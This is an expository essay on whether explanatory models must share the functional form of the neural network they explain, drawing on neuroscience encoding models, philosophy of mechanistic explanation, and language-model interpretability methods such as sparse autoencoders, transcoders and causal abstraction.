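# Should explanatory models share the functional form of the network they explain?

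## Explaining one network with another

An explanatory model of a neural network is a second model that researchers fit to the network and then study in its place. Neuroscientists show pictures to an animal or a person, record how the visual cortex responds, and fit a computer model that predicts those responses. Similarly, language model researchers train a simpler network to imitate one layer of a language model, then use the simpler network to explain that layer. In both cases, the network under study is the target and the fitted model is the explainer.

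The explainer is usually built differently from the target. It may have other kinds of units, fewer layers, different connections, or far fewer units active at once. Together, these properties make up a model's functional form, the kind of function it computes before anyone fits its parameters. People in both fields disagree about whether an explainer must share its target's functional form for the explanation to be true.

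### Units, layers and recurrence

An artificial neural network consists of units. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear function (ReLU), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019), in *Neural network models and deep learning*, describe the weighted sum as a way of comparing the inputs with the weights. For inputs of a given overall strength, the weighted sum is largest when the pattern of inputs matches the pattern of weights. A unit is therefore roughly a detector for one pattern, and the bias sets how good the match has to be.

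Units that take the same inputs and work in parallel form a layer. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and depth is the number of layers. Without activation functions, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With them, a single hidden layer can in principle approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes, given enough units. Kriegeskorte and Golan liken such a shallow network to a lookup table whose entries overlap and add up. A deep network can reuse the results of one layer in the next, so it often needs far fewer units. The approximation result makes it hard to infer a mechanism from behaviour, since networks with very different structures can produce nearly the same outputs.

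Even networks with the same architecture can have different weights but produce identical outputs. For example, reordering the units of a layer doesn't change the output, and neither does doubling the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU unit while halving its outgoing weights.

In a recurrent network the connections form loops, as they do in brains, so activity from one moment feeds into the next. One can unfold such a network in time by copying all its units once per time step, stacking the copies, and using the same weights between each copy and the next. The resulting network has no loops, is as deep as the number of time steps, and computes the same thing.

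### Encoding models in neuroscience

An encoding model predicts neural responses from a stimulus. The researcher takes a stimulus s, say a photograph, and computes a list of features f(s) from it. Sometimes a person designs these features by hand; sometimes they are the activations in one layer of a network that somebody has already trained on a task. A mapping function, usually linear, then turns the features into a predicted response for each recorded neuron, or for each voxel, a small block of tissue in a brain scan:

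r̂ = M f(s) + c

In this basic set-up, the brain data determine only M and c, while f stays fixed. There may be thousands of features and few recordings, so researchers usually penalise large weights in M, and they test the model on held-out data.

*Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) treats the linear map M as a model of the measurement, such as how an electrode array samples the neurons in a region or how a scanner averages over many of them. On this reading, f is the hypothesis about the brain. The paper contrasts encoding models with decoding models, which predict a property of the stimulus from brain activity. A decoder that can tell cats from dogs shows that a region carries the information, but it runs against the direction of sensory processing, so it reveals "the products, not the process" of the brain's computation. An encoding model runs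 from stimulus to response, as the brain does, and can at least be a candidate for the process.

### MLP layers and superposition

The need for an explainer is less obvious with a language model, because researchers can read every weight and record every activation. They need one largely because of the model's MLP layers.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. The running value of this vector is the residual stream. Each block of the transformer adds to the stream twice: attention brings in information from other tokens, and then the MLP layer transforms each token's vector on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps as follows, leaving out normalisation:

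h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier components have added. The MLP layer in its classic form is a network with one hidden layer:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

W₁ usually maps the vector into a much larger space, where the activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately. These coordinates are the model's neurons. Many current models use a gated version, in which a neuron's activation is the product σ(g)·u, where g and u are two weighted sums of the same input. A single ReLU unit cannot reproduce that product.

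Explaining an MLP layer neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) shows how this could be possible. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction if the directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. If features are rare, they are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear activation function can filter out much of the remaining noise.

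"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small ReLU networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

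*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example that can be checked by hand. Take two features, f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and store both in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. Reading them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) gives the right values unless both are 1, which happens with probability p². For p = 0.05, this recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are. What one finds in a representation therefore depends partly on the functional form of the tool used to read it.

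As Barez and colleagues stress, superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can also arise when there are no more features than neurons. Recent results also suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too quickly. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied the learned features meant to replace neurons and found that, in late layers, roughly half of the feature activity came from features that closely match a single neuron.

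### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions that outnumber the neurons, somebody has to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by rebuilding an activation vector x out of a small number of learned directions:

z = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here φ is an activation function such as ReLU, and z has many more entries than x, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. As a side effect, the penalty also influences which features appear.

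A transcoder keeps the architecture and changes the task. It takes the input x of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output y = MLP(x):

ŷ = W_dec φ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

with the loss ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note that the training objective is the only difference between the two. It is a large difference, all the same. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) spells out why: an SAE fitted to the layer's output has that output in front of it and needs only a sparse code for it, whereas a transcoder has to work out from x which features should be active as well as what they contribute to y.

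Transcoders are attractive because their connections are easy to read. If feature i in one layer has decoder direction d_i, and feature j in a later layer has encoder direction e_j, then i contributes z_i (d_i · e_j) directly to the input of j, where z_i is the activation of i. Only z_i changes from prompt to prompt, since the weights fix d_i · e_j. If SAEs are used on either side of an MLP layer instead, the path between their features runs through all the layer's neurons, and the strength of the connection varies with the input. With transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues could work out from the weights alone which tokens would most directly activate a feature in the first MLP layer of GPT2-small, an early OpenAI language model. The top tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. But the fixed connection belongs to the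 transcoder and, as Shi and colleagues point out, describes the target network only as far as the transcoder approximates the layer it stands for.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) departs further from the target network's layout. Its features take their input at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the prediction for layer ℓ is a sum over features from layers 1 to ℓ. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with CLTs to form a "replacement model". Their largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases.

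### The components of functional form

A small function shows how the same outputs can come from different forms. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses the absolute value, which two ReLU units compute exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first term is active only for positive x, and the second only for negative x. One unit is enough if the input also has a direct connection to the output, because |x| = 2 ReLU(x) − x. The four-unit network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) equals |x| between −1 and 1 but stays at 1 outside that range. Someone who fitted and tested it only on inputs between −1 and 1 could not detect that it differs from |x| elsewhere.

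Real explainers can differ from their targets in several respects at once, and the consequences are not the same for each:

- The mapping function translates the explainer's activity into the target's. It sits between the two models, and the more flexible it is, the more difference in form a good fit can hide. In an encoding model it is M; in a transcoder the decoder does this job.
- The unit nonlinearity is the function that a single unit applies to its inputs. A ReLU transcoder fitted to a gated MLP layer has the wrong one.
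- Depth is the number of nonlinear steps in sequence from input to output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a toy case in which CLTs turn a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step computations.
- Wiring is the pattern of connections, including loops and connections that skip layers. A network without loops that predicts responses of the brain differs from it here.
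- Sparsity can mean that few units are active at a time or that few connections are nonzero. SAEs and transcoders impose the first of these whether or not the target has it.

### Three strengths of claim

How much a mismatch in functional form matters depends on what the explanatory model is meant to show. The weakest claim is that the model predicts the target network's activity. Held-out data can establish this, but only for the kind of inputs tested. Kriegeskorte and Douglas apply this limit strictly. In their view, new recordings of the brain's response to the same pictures support a claim only about those pictures, so a claim about natural images in general requires testing on new natural images.

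A stronger claim is that the explainer shows what information the target represents, and in what format. Good predictions alone do not establish this. With a freely fitted linear map, the features f₁ and f₂ predict exactly as well as f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, so accurate predictions are not evidence that the brain uses one pair rather than the other. Kriegeskorte and Douglas, following an earlier author, use the term "feature fallacy" for the mistake of inferring from good predictions that the brain uses the model's features.

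The strongest claim for an explainer is that it reaches its outputs by the same intermediate steps as the target, a property called mechanistic faithfulness. Olah thinks the field underestimated how much more it was taking on when it moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models a representation, and if its features are clear and account for the activations, it is a valid guide to what those activations contain. A transcoder models a computation, and it can have clear features and low error but still compute the answer by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms for each prompt so that their replacement model's output exactly matches the original's, but they warn that even this does not guarantee a shared mechanism. They check for one by perturbing features and comparing the effects in the two models.

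Shi and colleagues propose a finer division into six levels, which they say do not form a strict chain. For instance, an explainer might preserve a network's behaviour without identifying the network's own feature directions.

The absolute value shows that an explainer can be right about a network's predictions and the information it contains, but wrong about the effect of switching off a unit. Let the target be ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and the explainer 2 ReLU(x) − x. Their outputs are equal for every input, inside or outside the range of the data. The explainer is also right about the information present, because it carries x itself, and x can be read linearly from the target's two units as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). But if we set x = 3 and switch off the unit ReLU(x), which both networks have, the target's output drops from 3 to 0, while the explainer's drops from 3 to −3.

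## What a model must share with its target to explain it

Philosophers of neuroscience have argued for two decades about what a model needs, beyond good predictions, to count as an explanation. The argument began with equations for single nerve cells and later moved to deep networks as models of vision. It is relevant to functional form because most of the disputed models predict well but contain terms that may not correspond to anything in the brain.

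### Matching parts to parts

*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) gives the strictest answer. It argues that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than just redescribing it, only if the model maps plausibly onto the mechanism behind the phenomenon. Under this model-to-mechanism-mapping (3M) requirement, the model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, activities or organisation, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. A unit's nonlinearity is one of these dependencies, so 3M covers it.

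One of their cases is the difference-of-Gaussians model of receptive fields. A cell's receptive field is the area of the visual scene where light affects its firing. Many cells in the retina, and in the relay station between the eye and the cortex, fire more when light falls on a small central spot and less when it falls on the ring around it. The model gives light at distance r from the centre the weight

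w(r) = A exp(−r²/2a²) − B exp(−r²/2b²), with a < b

The predicted response is the light at each point multiplied by that point's weight, summed over all points. The narrow first curve produces the excitatory centre, and the wider second curve produces the inhibitory surround.

Under 3M, the formula needs more than a good fit to count as an explanation. The data constrain only the difference between the two curves. Adding the same third curve to both would mean more excitation and more inhibition everywhere, but it would not change any prediction. The formula would start to explain the receptive field if the curves stood for separate inputs, say one from cells that excite the recorded cell and one from cells that inhibit it. An experimenter could check this by blocking the inhibitory cells, which should bring B to zero and leave A unchanged.

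Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, holds that computational models explain to the extent that they describe the mechanism. On this graded standard, a model with the right inputs and the wrong output function can still explain part of what a cell does. This is more practical than requiring a counterpart for every variable, which would disqualify a model for a single arbitrary parameter, and almost every fitted model has one.

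### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

The case that philosophers have fought over most is the model of the action potential, the brief electrical spike that nerve cells use to signal. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published it in 1952, after experiments on the giant axon of the squid. They wrote the total current across the cell's membrane as

I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + G_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + G_l (V − V_l)

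The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The other three are currents of potassium, sodium and other ions, and each is a conductance (how easily the ions cross) multiplied by a driving force. G_K and G_Na are the maximum conductances for potassium and sodium. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. For example, if n is 0.8, n⁴ is about 0.41, so the potassium conductance is about 41% of its maximum.

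The equations predicted the threshold, shape and speed of the spike, and the work won a Nobel Prize. Hodgkin and Huxley knew very little about ion channels, the protein pores that let the ions through, when they chose n⁴ and m³h. They chose these expressions because they fitted the measurements and were simple to calculate with. They pictured potassium crossing only where four particles were all in position, with n as the chance that any given particle was. But they warned that the fit was no evidence for this picture, because "equations of very different form" would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour just as well.

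Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, agrees with them. He compares the expressions for n, m and h to Ptolemy's epicycles, which gave the positions of the planets without showing why they move. Equations alone also don't show what causes what. The formula linking a pendulum's length to its period can be used to calculate either from the other, although only the length is a cause. Craver grants that the equations, together with what physiologists already knew about ion flows, gave a partial explanation, or "mechanism sketch". The sketch lacked an account of how the membrane changes its conductance, which stayed uncertain for a long time. At Biophysical Society meetings between 1965 and 1973, senior scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to state first that they were not implying anything about mechanism.

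Craver wants a model to do more than fit the data because an explanation lets one say what would happen under a wider range of changes. The equations do fairly well by that standard. For example, tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, prevents action potentials, and setting G_Na to zero represents its effect in the model. But one cannot work out from the equations how a change in the channel protein would alter n or m.

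Levy (2014), in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, reads the history differently. Right after their warning, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that they considered it established that fairly simple changes in permeability were "a sufficient explanation" of a wide range of phenomena. Levy then distinguishes sketches from abstractions. A sketch has gaps because its makers didn't know enough, and filling the gaps would improve it. An abstraction leaves out details on purpose because they make no difference to the question.

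For Levy, the question was how events in a huge number of molecules add up to a spike in a whole cell. Answering it takes only a simple picture in which the membrane has many gates. Each gate is either open or closed, lets one kind of ion through, and acts independently of the others, with a probability of opening that depends on voltage. With 10,000 gates and a probability of 0.1, about 1,000 are open at any moment, and that number typically varies by only about 30. The total conductance is therefore nearly smooth, even though each gate opens and closes at random. How the protein in each gate opens makes no difference to this total.

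Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for the skeletal picture. They looked for but did not find the electrical signature of the main alternative, in which carrier molecules carry ions across the membrane. They also found that temperature changed how fast the conductance rose but not how high, as expected if warmth speeds up the gates without adding any. Better evidence came in 1980, when Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher recorded from single sodium channels. Each channel switched on and off in steps, and the sum of several hundred recordings looked like the current of a whole cell. They showed this without knowing the channel's structure.

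Marcel Weber defended the model before Levy did, arguing that it explains by means of physical laws. Craver replied in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* by again defending Hodgkin and Huxley's own disclaimer. Levy's defence seems stronger to me than an appeal to laws, because Levy names the assumptions that have to be true and cites experiments that tested them.

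The exponent in n⁴ shows how little one can infer about mechanism from a nonlinearity that fits well. The potassium channel does have four subunits that change shape as it opens. Hodgkin and Huxley had also speculated that their particles crossed the membrane, which the subunits do not do. The quality of the fit gave no way to tell that only the number of particles matched the channel's structure.

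### Canonical computations and minimal models

A different objection to 3M is that some questions are not about one mechanism at all. Certain operations turn up in many neural circuits built from different parts, and some neuroscientists call them canonical neural computations. The best-known example is normalisation, in which a cell's response to its own input is divided by the activity of a wider group. For a cell that prefers pattern 1, a simple version is

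R₁ = D₁ / (σ + D₁ + D₂)

where D₁ and D₂ measure how strongly the image drives cells that prefer patterns 1 and 2, and σ is a constant. Researchers have found normalisation in the visual cortex of mammals and in the olfactory system of flies.

Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that listing the parts of one of these circuits would not explain why so many circuits perform the same operation. A better answer is that normalisation reduces the overlap between what different neurons signal and makes good use of each neuron's limited range. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, calls this an efficient coding explanation, which specifies the function the neurons compute and uses information theory to explain why that function is a good one. Models that give such explanations often fail 3M, but they can still be used to answer questions about how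 a neuron would have responded to a different stimulus. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, makes a similar case for a model from dynamical systems theory. Ross treats it as a minimal model, which explains behaviour common to many systems by leaving out the details in which they differ.

This defence lets the model's parts match the target's less closely, but the function must still match. If the explanation is that neurons normalise, they must actually do so. Suppose σ = 1 and an image contains only pattern 1. The normalising cell's response is D₁/(1 + D₁), and a linear-nonlinear (LN) unit, which takes a weighted sum and passes it through a fixed curve, can match it exactly. When both patterns appear at once, each with a drive of 1, the normalising cell's response drops from 1/2 to 1/3, while an LN unit that takes in only pattern 1 stays at 1/2. A negative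 weight on pattern 2 could correct the LN unit's response in this case, but no single weight would do so for every combination of drives. Someone who tested one pattern at a time would therefore find that the LN unit fits perfectly, even though it computes the wrong function.

### When better predictions explain less

Real models of the visual system have had the same problem. Chirimuuta describes three generations of them. LN models predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on natural images. Models with interactions between neurons, including normalisation, did better but still fell short. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, did much better. One such network, fitted to recordings from retinal cells during movies of random noise, also predicted the cells' responses to natural scenes reasonably well.

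Decoders of the motor cortex turn brain activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic limb. The early ones assumed that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement, that its firing rate varies with the cosine of the angle between the movement and that direction, and that the preferred directions are spread evenly. These assumptions are false, but researchers used such decoders for nearly thirty years. A recurrent network later proved faster and more accurate.

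Chirimuuta argues that each gain in prediction came with some loss of understanding. The test of understanding, borrowed from work on physical theories, is whether scientists can see roughly what a model implies without doing the calculation. They can with the early motor decoder. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, the arm should move down and slightly to the left. They can't make a comparable estimate from the recurrent network. Chirimuuta thinks that better tools for interpreting networks will not remove the trade-off, because even the full equation would have far too many terms. Chirimuuta concludes that understanding doesn't require a true description, and that a model can help people understand a system partly by distorting it.

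I think this is right about convenience but too generous about understanding. A simple model gives clear expectations, but in the two-pattern case the expectation was wrong. The simple model offers understanding only of the conditions in which its error makes no difference, and one needs a more accurate model or an experiment to identify them. Chirimuuta's cases are also narrower than they may sound, because the networks in them are general-purpose curve fitters that nobody meant as models of brain anatomy. Chirimuuta treats networks built to resemble the visual system as a separate case.

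### Runnable models and differences between brains

Cao and Yamins (2021) set out to defend those networks in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. They keep the idea behind 3M but relax it in two ways, and call the result 3M++. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), the usual reason for relaxing 3M is that it seems to require a fairly direct correspondence between the parts of a model and the parts of the mechanism.

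The first change is about abstraction. Cao and Yamins allow a model to leave out detail as long as it is still runnable, meaning that it takes the same kind of input as the real system and performs the task on new examples. A model of vision, for example, has to start from pixels and recognise objects in pictures that were not used to build it. A diagram with one box per brain area cannot recognise anything, so a runnable model needs many units within each area.

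The second change allows for differences between individual animals. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so if a model had to match one monkey's visual system unit for unit, another monkey would fail the same test. Neuroscientists already compare animals by fitting a transform from one brain's activity to the other's. Cao and Yamins propose to hold models to the same standard, using whatever class of transforms works between animals.

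A runnable model keeps enough detail to do the task in some way, but that may not be how its target does it. Craver's paper, written long before 3M++, contains a good example. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, including numbers that nobody has tried before, but most people do not multiply that way. So whether a model explains its target depends mostly on how it compares with neural activity.

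Cao and Yamins accept an approximate unit nonlinearity. Their networks use LN units, as ordinary artificial networks do, which they call a provisional and not completely accurate description of real neurons. If physiologists established a better one, modellers could adopt it without changing the argument for 3M++. Cao and Yamins also think the error is not peculiar to network models, since many experimental analyses rest on the same approximation. By about 2010, the failure to describe higher visual areas had led researchers to ask whether LN units were too simple, whether the models needed feedback, and whether the timing of spikes mattered as well as their rate. Cao and Yamins respond by pointing to the predictive success of the networks that followed. That success is a reason to keep working with LN units, but it is weaker evidence that neurons are LN units, given Hodgkin and Huxley's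 point about equations of a different form.

In a companion paper, Cao and Yamins say that nobody fitted these networks' internal parameters to the brain, in reply to the objection that a network with enough parameters can fit anything. Researchers trained the networks to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using about as many layers as the ventral visual pathway (the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition) has areas. They then fitted a linear map from the networks' units to recorded neurons. The upper layers predicted neurons late in the pathway, and the middle layers predicted neurons in the middle. The networks did at least as well as models fitted directly to the neural data. They also predicted the late neurons better than an idealised model with perfect knowledge of the object categories, so shared category information alone doesn't explain the result.

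Cao and Yamins explain this by the difficulty of the task. If recognising objects is hard enough, there may be few ways to do it, and evolution and training will tend to find similar ones. Their example is V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a one-layer network to transmit images using as little activity as possible, and it developed edge-detecting filters much like those of V1 neurons, though no one had built them in. An early layer of a deep network trained to recognise objects predicts V1 better than the one-layer network does, which Cao and Yamins take to mean that V1 is shaped by what later areas need from it.

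The objection that this is just curve fitting does seem to fail for the features, though researchers still have to fit the linear map. The argument from the task's difficulty is weaker, because a hard task can narrow the range of useful representations without determining how the units compute them. For example, two networks could learn similar features in their middle layers using different nonlinearities.

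### Which features of the model count

Colaço, Poldrack, Craver and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, suggest that much of this disagreement comes from a badly posed question. They ask researchers to state what they mean by explanation, which phenomenon they want to explain, and which features of the model they attribute to the brain. They add that a model usually supplies only part of an explanation. When someone calls a model unintelligible, it also matters whether they mean the network itself or the fitted map from the network to the brain.

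The request about features is the most useful one for functional form. A mismatch between the number of units in a layer and the number of neurons in the matching brain area is no objection to a network, because nobody thinks those numbers are the same. Many researchers do claim that the order of the layers matches the order of the areas, and that claim could be false. Colaço and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love, who replaced a network's own activity with brain activity. The brain activity supported the network's categorisation only when they mapped it to a high layer, even if it came from early visual areas. This is evidence against matching successive layers to successive areas, but not against other claims about the network.

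This also makes the difference-of-Gaussians model easier to defend. A researcher can claim that cells in the relay station subtract a broad signal from a narrow one without claiming that either signal is exactly Gaussian. But a researcher could also wait for a feature of the model to fail and then say they never attributed it to the brain. Stating which features they attribute to the brain before running the test would prevent this.

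### Representation and computation in language models

Researchers who study language models can consider this question separately from the limits of measurement, because they can measure anything their explanatory models leave out.

As Olah argues, how much a difference in form matters depends on whether the explainer models a representation, as an SAE does, or a computation, as a transcoder does. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, u and v, and an explainer that models the representation describes them by their sum and difference, s = u + v and d = u − v. The description may be awkward, but it is accurate about what the layer contains.

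An explainer that uses the sum and difference of u and v can describe the state exactly, but it can give the wrong answer when the next step applies a nonlinearity. Suppose the target applies a ReLU to u and v separately, so that u = 1 and v = −1 become 1 and 0. The explainer starts from s = u + v = 0 and d = u − v = 2. Applying a ReLU to each of these changes nothing, so translating back gives 1 and −1.

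A transcoder would not normally make such a crude mistake, because its training penalises wrong outputs. It also has to match the target after a single nonlinear step, which limits how much its computation can differ from the target's. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same program. But a transcoder can still compute that single step differently from the target. In Olah's toy example, the target takes the absolute value of each input separately, and one particular input appears repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder learns a feature that recognises this input and produces the answer for it, although the target has no such feature. Olah presents the note as preliminary, and the example is small, but it shows that the problem can occur.

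Olah also distinguishes unfaithful explainers from clumsy ones. If a target represents a continuous quantity and the explainer splits it into many separate features, the explanation may be accurate but tedious to read.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the demand for matching steps into a definition of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer match the model's own on a chosen set of data. They borrow the word "runnable" from Cao and Yamins and add that one should be able to locate each stage of the explanation in the model. The definition is clear, but whether an explanation meets it depends on how finely one chooses to divide the model into layers. If the activations that matter are the outputs of whole MLP layers, Olah's memorising transcoder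 passes on its training data. If they include the hidden neurons inside an MLP layer, almost every transcoder fails, since its features are not those neurons.

### A wrong nonlinearity under each account

A gated unit with output ReLU(g)·u, where g and u are its two weighted sums, illustrates how these positions differ. Suppose that g and u are equal and lie between 0 and 2 in all the available data. The output is then g², and the explainer ReLU(g) + 2 ReLU(g − 1) is never off by more than 0.25. If we hold g at 2 and set u to 0, the target's output falls to 0, while the explainer's stays at 4.

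By Kaplan and Craver's standard, this explainer does not explain the unit, because nothing in it corresponds to u. By Kaplan's graded version, it would count as a partial explanation because it includes g. Levy's defence of abstraction does not justify leaving out u, because it applies to details that make no difference, and the unit's response depends entirely on u once u stops following g. Chirimuuta could still value the explainer as an aid to thought, since "the unit responds when g is large" is easy to reason with, but that rule is reliable only while g and u move together.

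Cao and Yamins would accept the ReLU form provisionally and revise it when new inputs exposed the error. Their test would never expose it if the new inputs also kept g and u equal. Colaço and colleagues would ask what the researcher had claimed. The same fit equally supports the true claim that the unit is sensitive to g and the false claim that it depends only on g. Under Olah's distinction, an SAE fitted to the unit's output could record a value of 4 without implying anything about where the value came from. A transcoder implies that the value came from g alone, which anyone can check in a language model by changing u.

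## When a description of a different form can be correct

Intervening on u exposed the error in the ReLU explainer of the gated unit, but interventions can also support an explainer, even one with no units or layers. Under the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm is a true description of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. This definition provides the strongest formal argument that an explainer does not need to share its target's functional form.

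### Swapping a value between two inputs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value.

To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of network units and a function that computes the variable's value from that group. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the values computed from the network match those in the algorithm no matter which variables the researcher fixes.

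The usual test is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activity of a group of units, then runs it on a base input with the recorded activity pasted into those units. They do the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

Take an algorithm that adds three numbers in two steps, S = a + b and then Y = S + c, where a can be negative but b and c cannot. A network with three ReLU units gives the same totals:

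h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(−a − b), h₃ = ReLU(c)

y = h₁ − h₂ + h₃

We assign S to the pair h₁ and h₂, and compute it as h₁ − h₂. On the base input (2, 3, 4), the units have the values (5, 0, 4) and the output is 9. On the source input (−9, 7, 1), they are (0, 2, 1) and the output is −1. If we rerun the base input with h₁ and h₂ taken from the source, the units become (0, 2, 4) and the output is 2. The algorithm also gives 2 when we add the source's S, which is −2, to the base's c, which is 4. The network and the algorithm agree for every other pair of inputs as well. The algorithm therefore describes the network correctly, although it has no ReLUs or layers and has one variable where the network has two units.

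An algorithm can also fail the test even if its totals always match the network's. One such rival computes T = b + c first and then Y = a + T. The source's T is 8, so after the swap the rival predicts 2 + 8 = 10. None of the eight ways to choose which of the three units to paste in makes the network output 10. Interchange interventions can thus distinguish two algorithms whose ordinary outputs are identical.

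*Causal Abstraction* (2023) breaks constructive abstraction down into three operations: leaving out variables, merging variables, and merging values. The addition example only merges variables, but Geiger and colleagues give an example that leaves out a whole layer. Their algorithm checks whether two pairs of symbols both match or both differ, using one logic gate for each pair and a third to compare the results. Their network performs the same task with two hidden layers of four ReLU units. The gate for the first pair corresponds to two units in the first hidden layer, which are equal exactly when the symbols in that pair match. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer, but the algorithm still counts as an abstraction of the network because it only has to capture how the first layer affects the output. A correct description can therefore have fewer steps than the network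 it describes, as long as nobody reads it as an account of the steps it leaves out.

### Variables spread over several units

Trained networks rarely have a separate group of units for each variable in an algorithm. In an earlier study, Geiger and others trained a network on a version of the matching task and found that no grouping of its units fitted the algorithm. The algorithm did fit after they rotated a hidden layer's activation space, so that each variable had its own directions instead of its own units.

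The addition example shows why this helps. Suppose a layer holds S and c only in the mixed form p = S + 2c and q = 2S − c, and the network computes its output as (3p + q)/5, which equals S + c. The base has S = 5 and c = 4, so p = 13 and q = 6. The source has S = −2 and c = 1, so p = 0 and q = −5. If we swap in the source's S, the algorithm predicts −2 + 4 = 2. Pasting in the source's p instead gives 1.2, and pasting in its q gives 6.8. But if we first solve for S and c, swap S, and convert back, we get p = 6 and q = −8, and the output is 2.

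The invertible function that does this conversion is called the alignment map. It has the same role as the mapping function in an encoding model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the map by gradient descent. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a single trial, which rotates the base and source activations, swaps the part that belongs to the variable, rotates back, and lets the network continue. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

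### How a flexible map can fit any algorithm

The definition does not limit how complicated the alignment map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit the test is empty. If the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task passes every possible interchange intervention on every network that meets five conditions:

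- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

A language model can easily meet these conditions. Sutter and colleagues show, for instance, that a transformer with random weights meets the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

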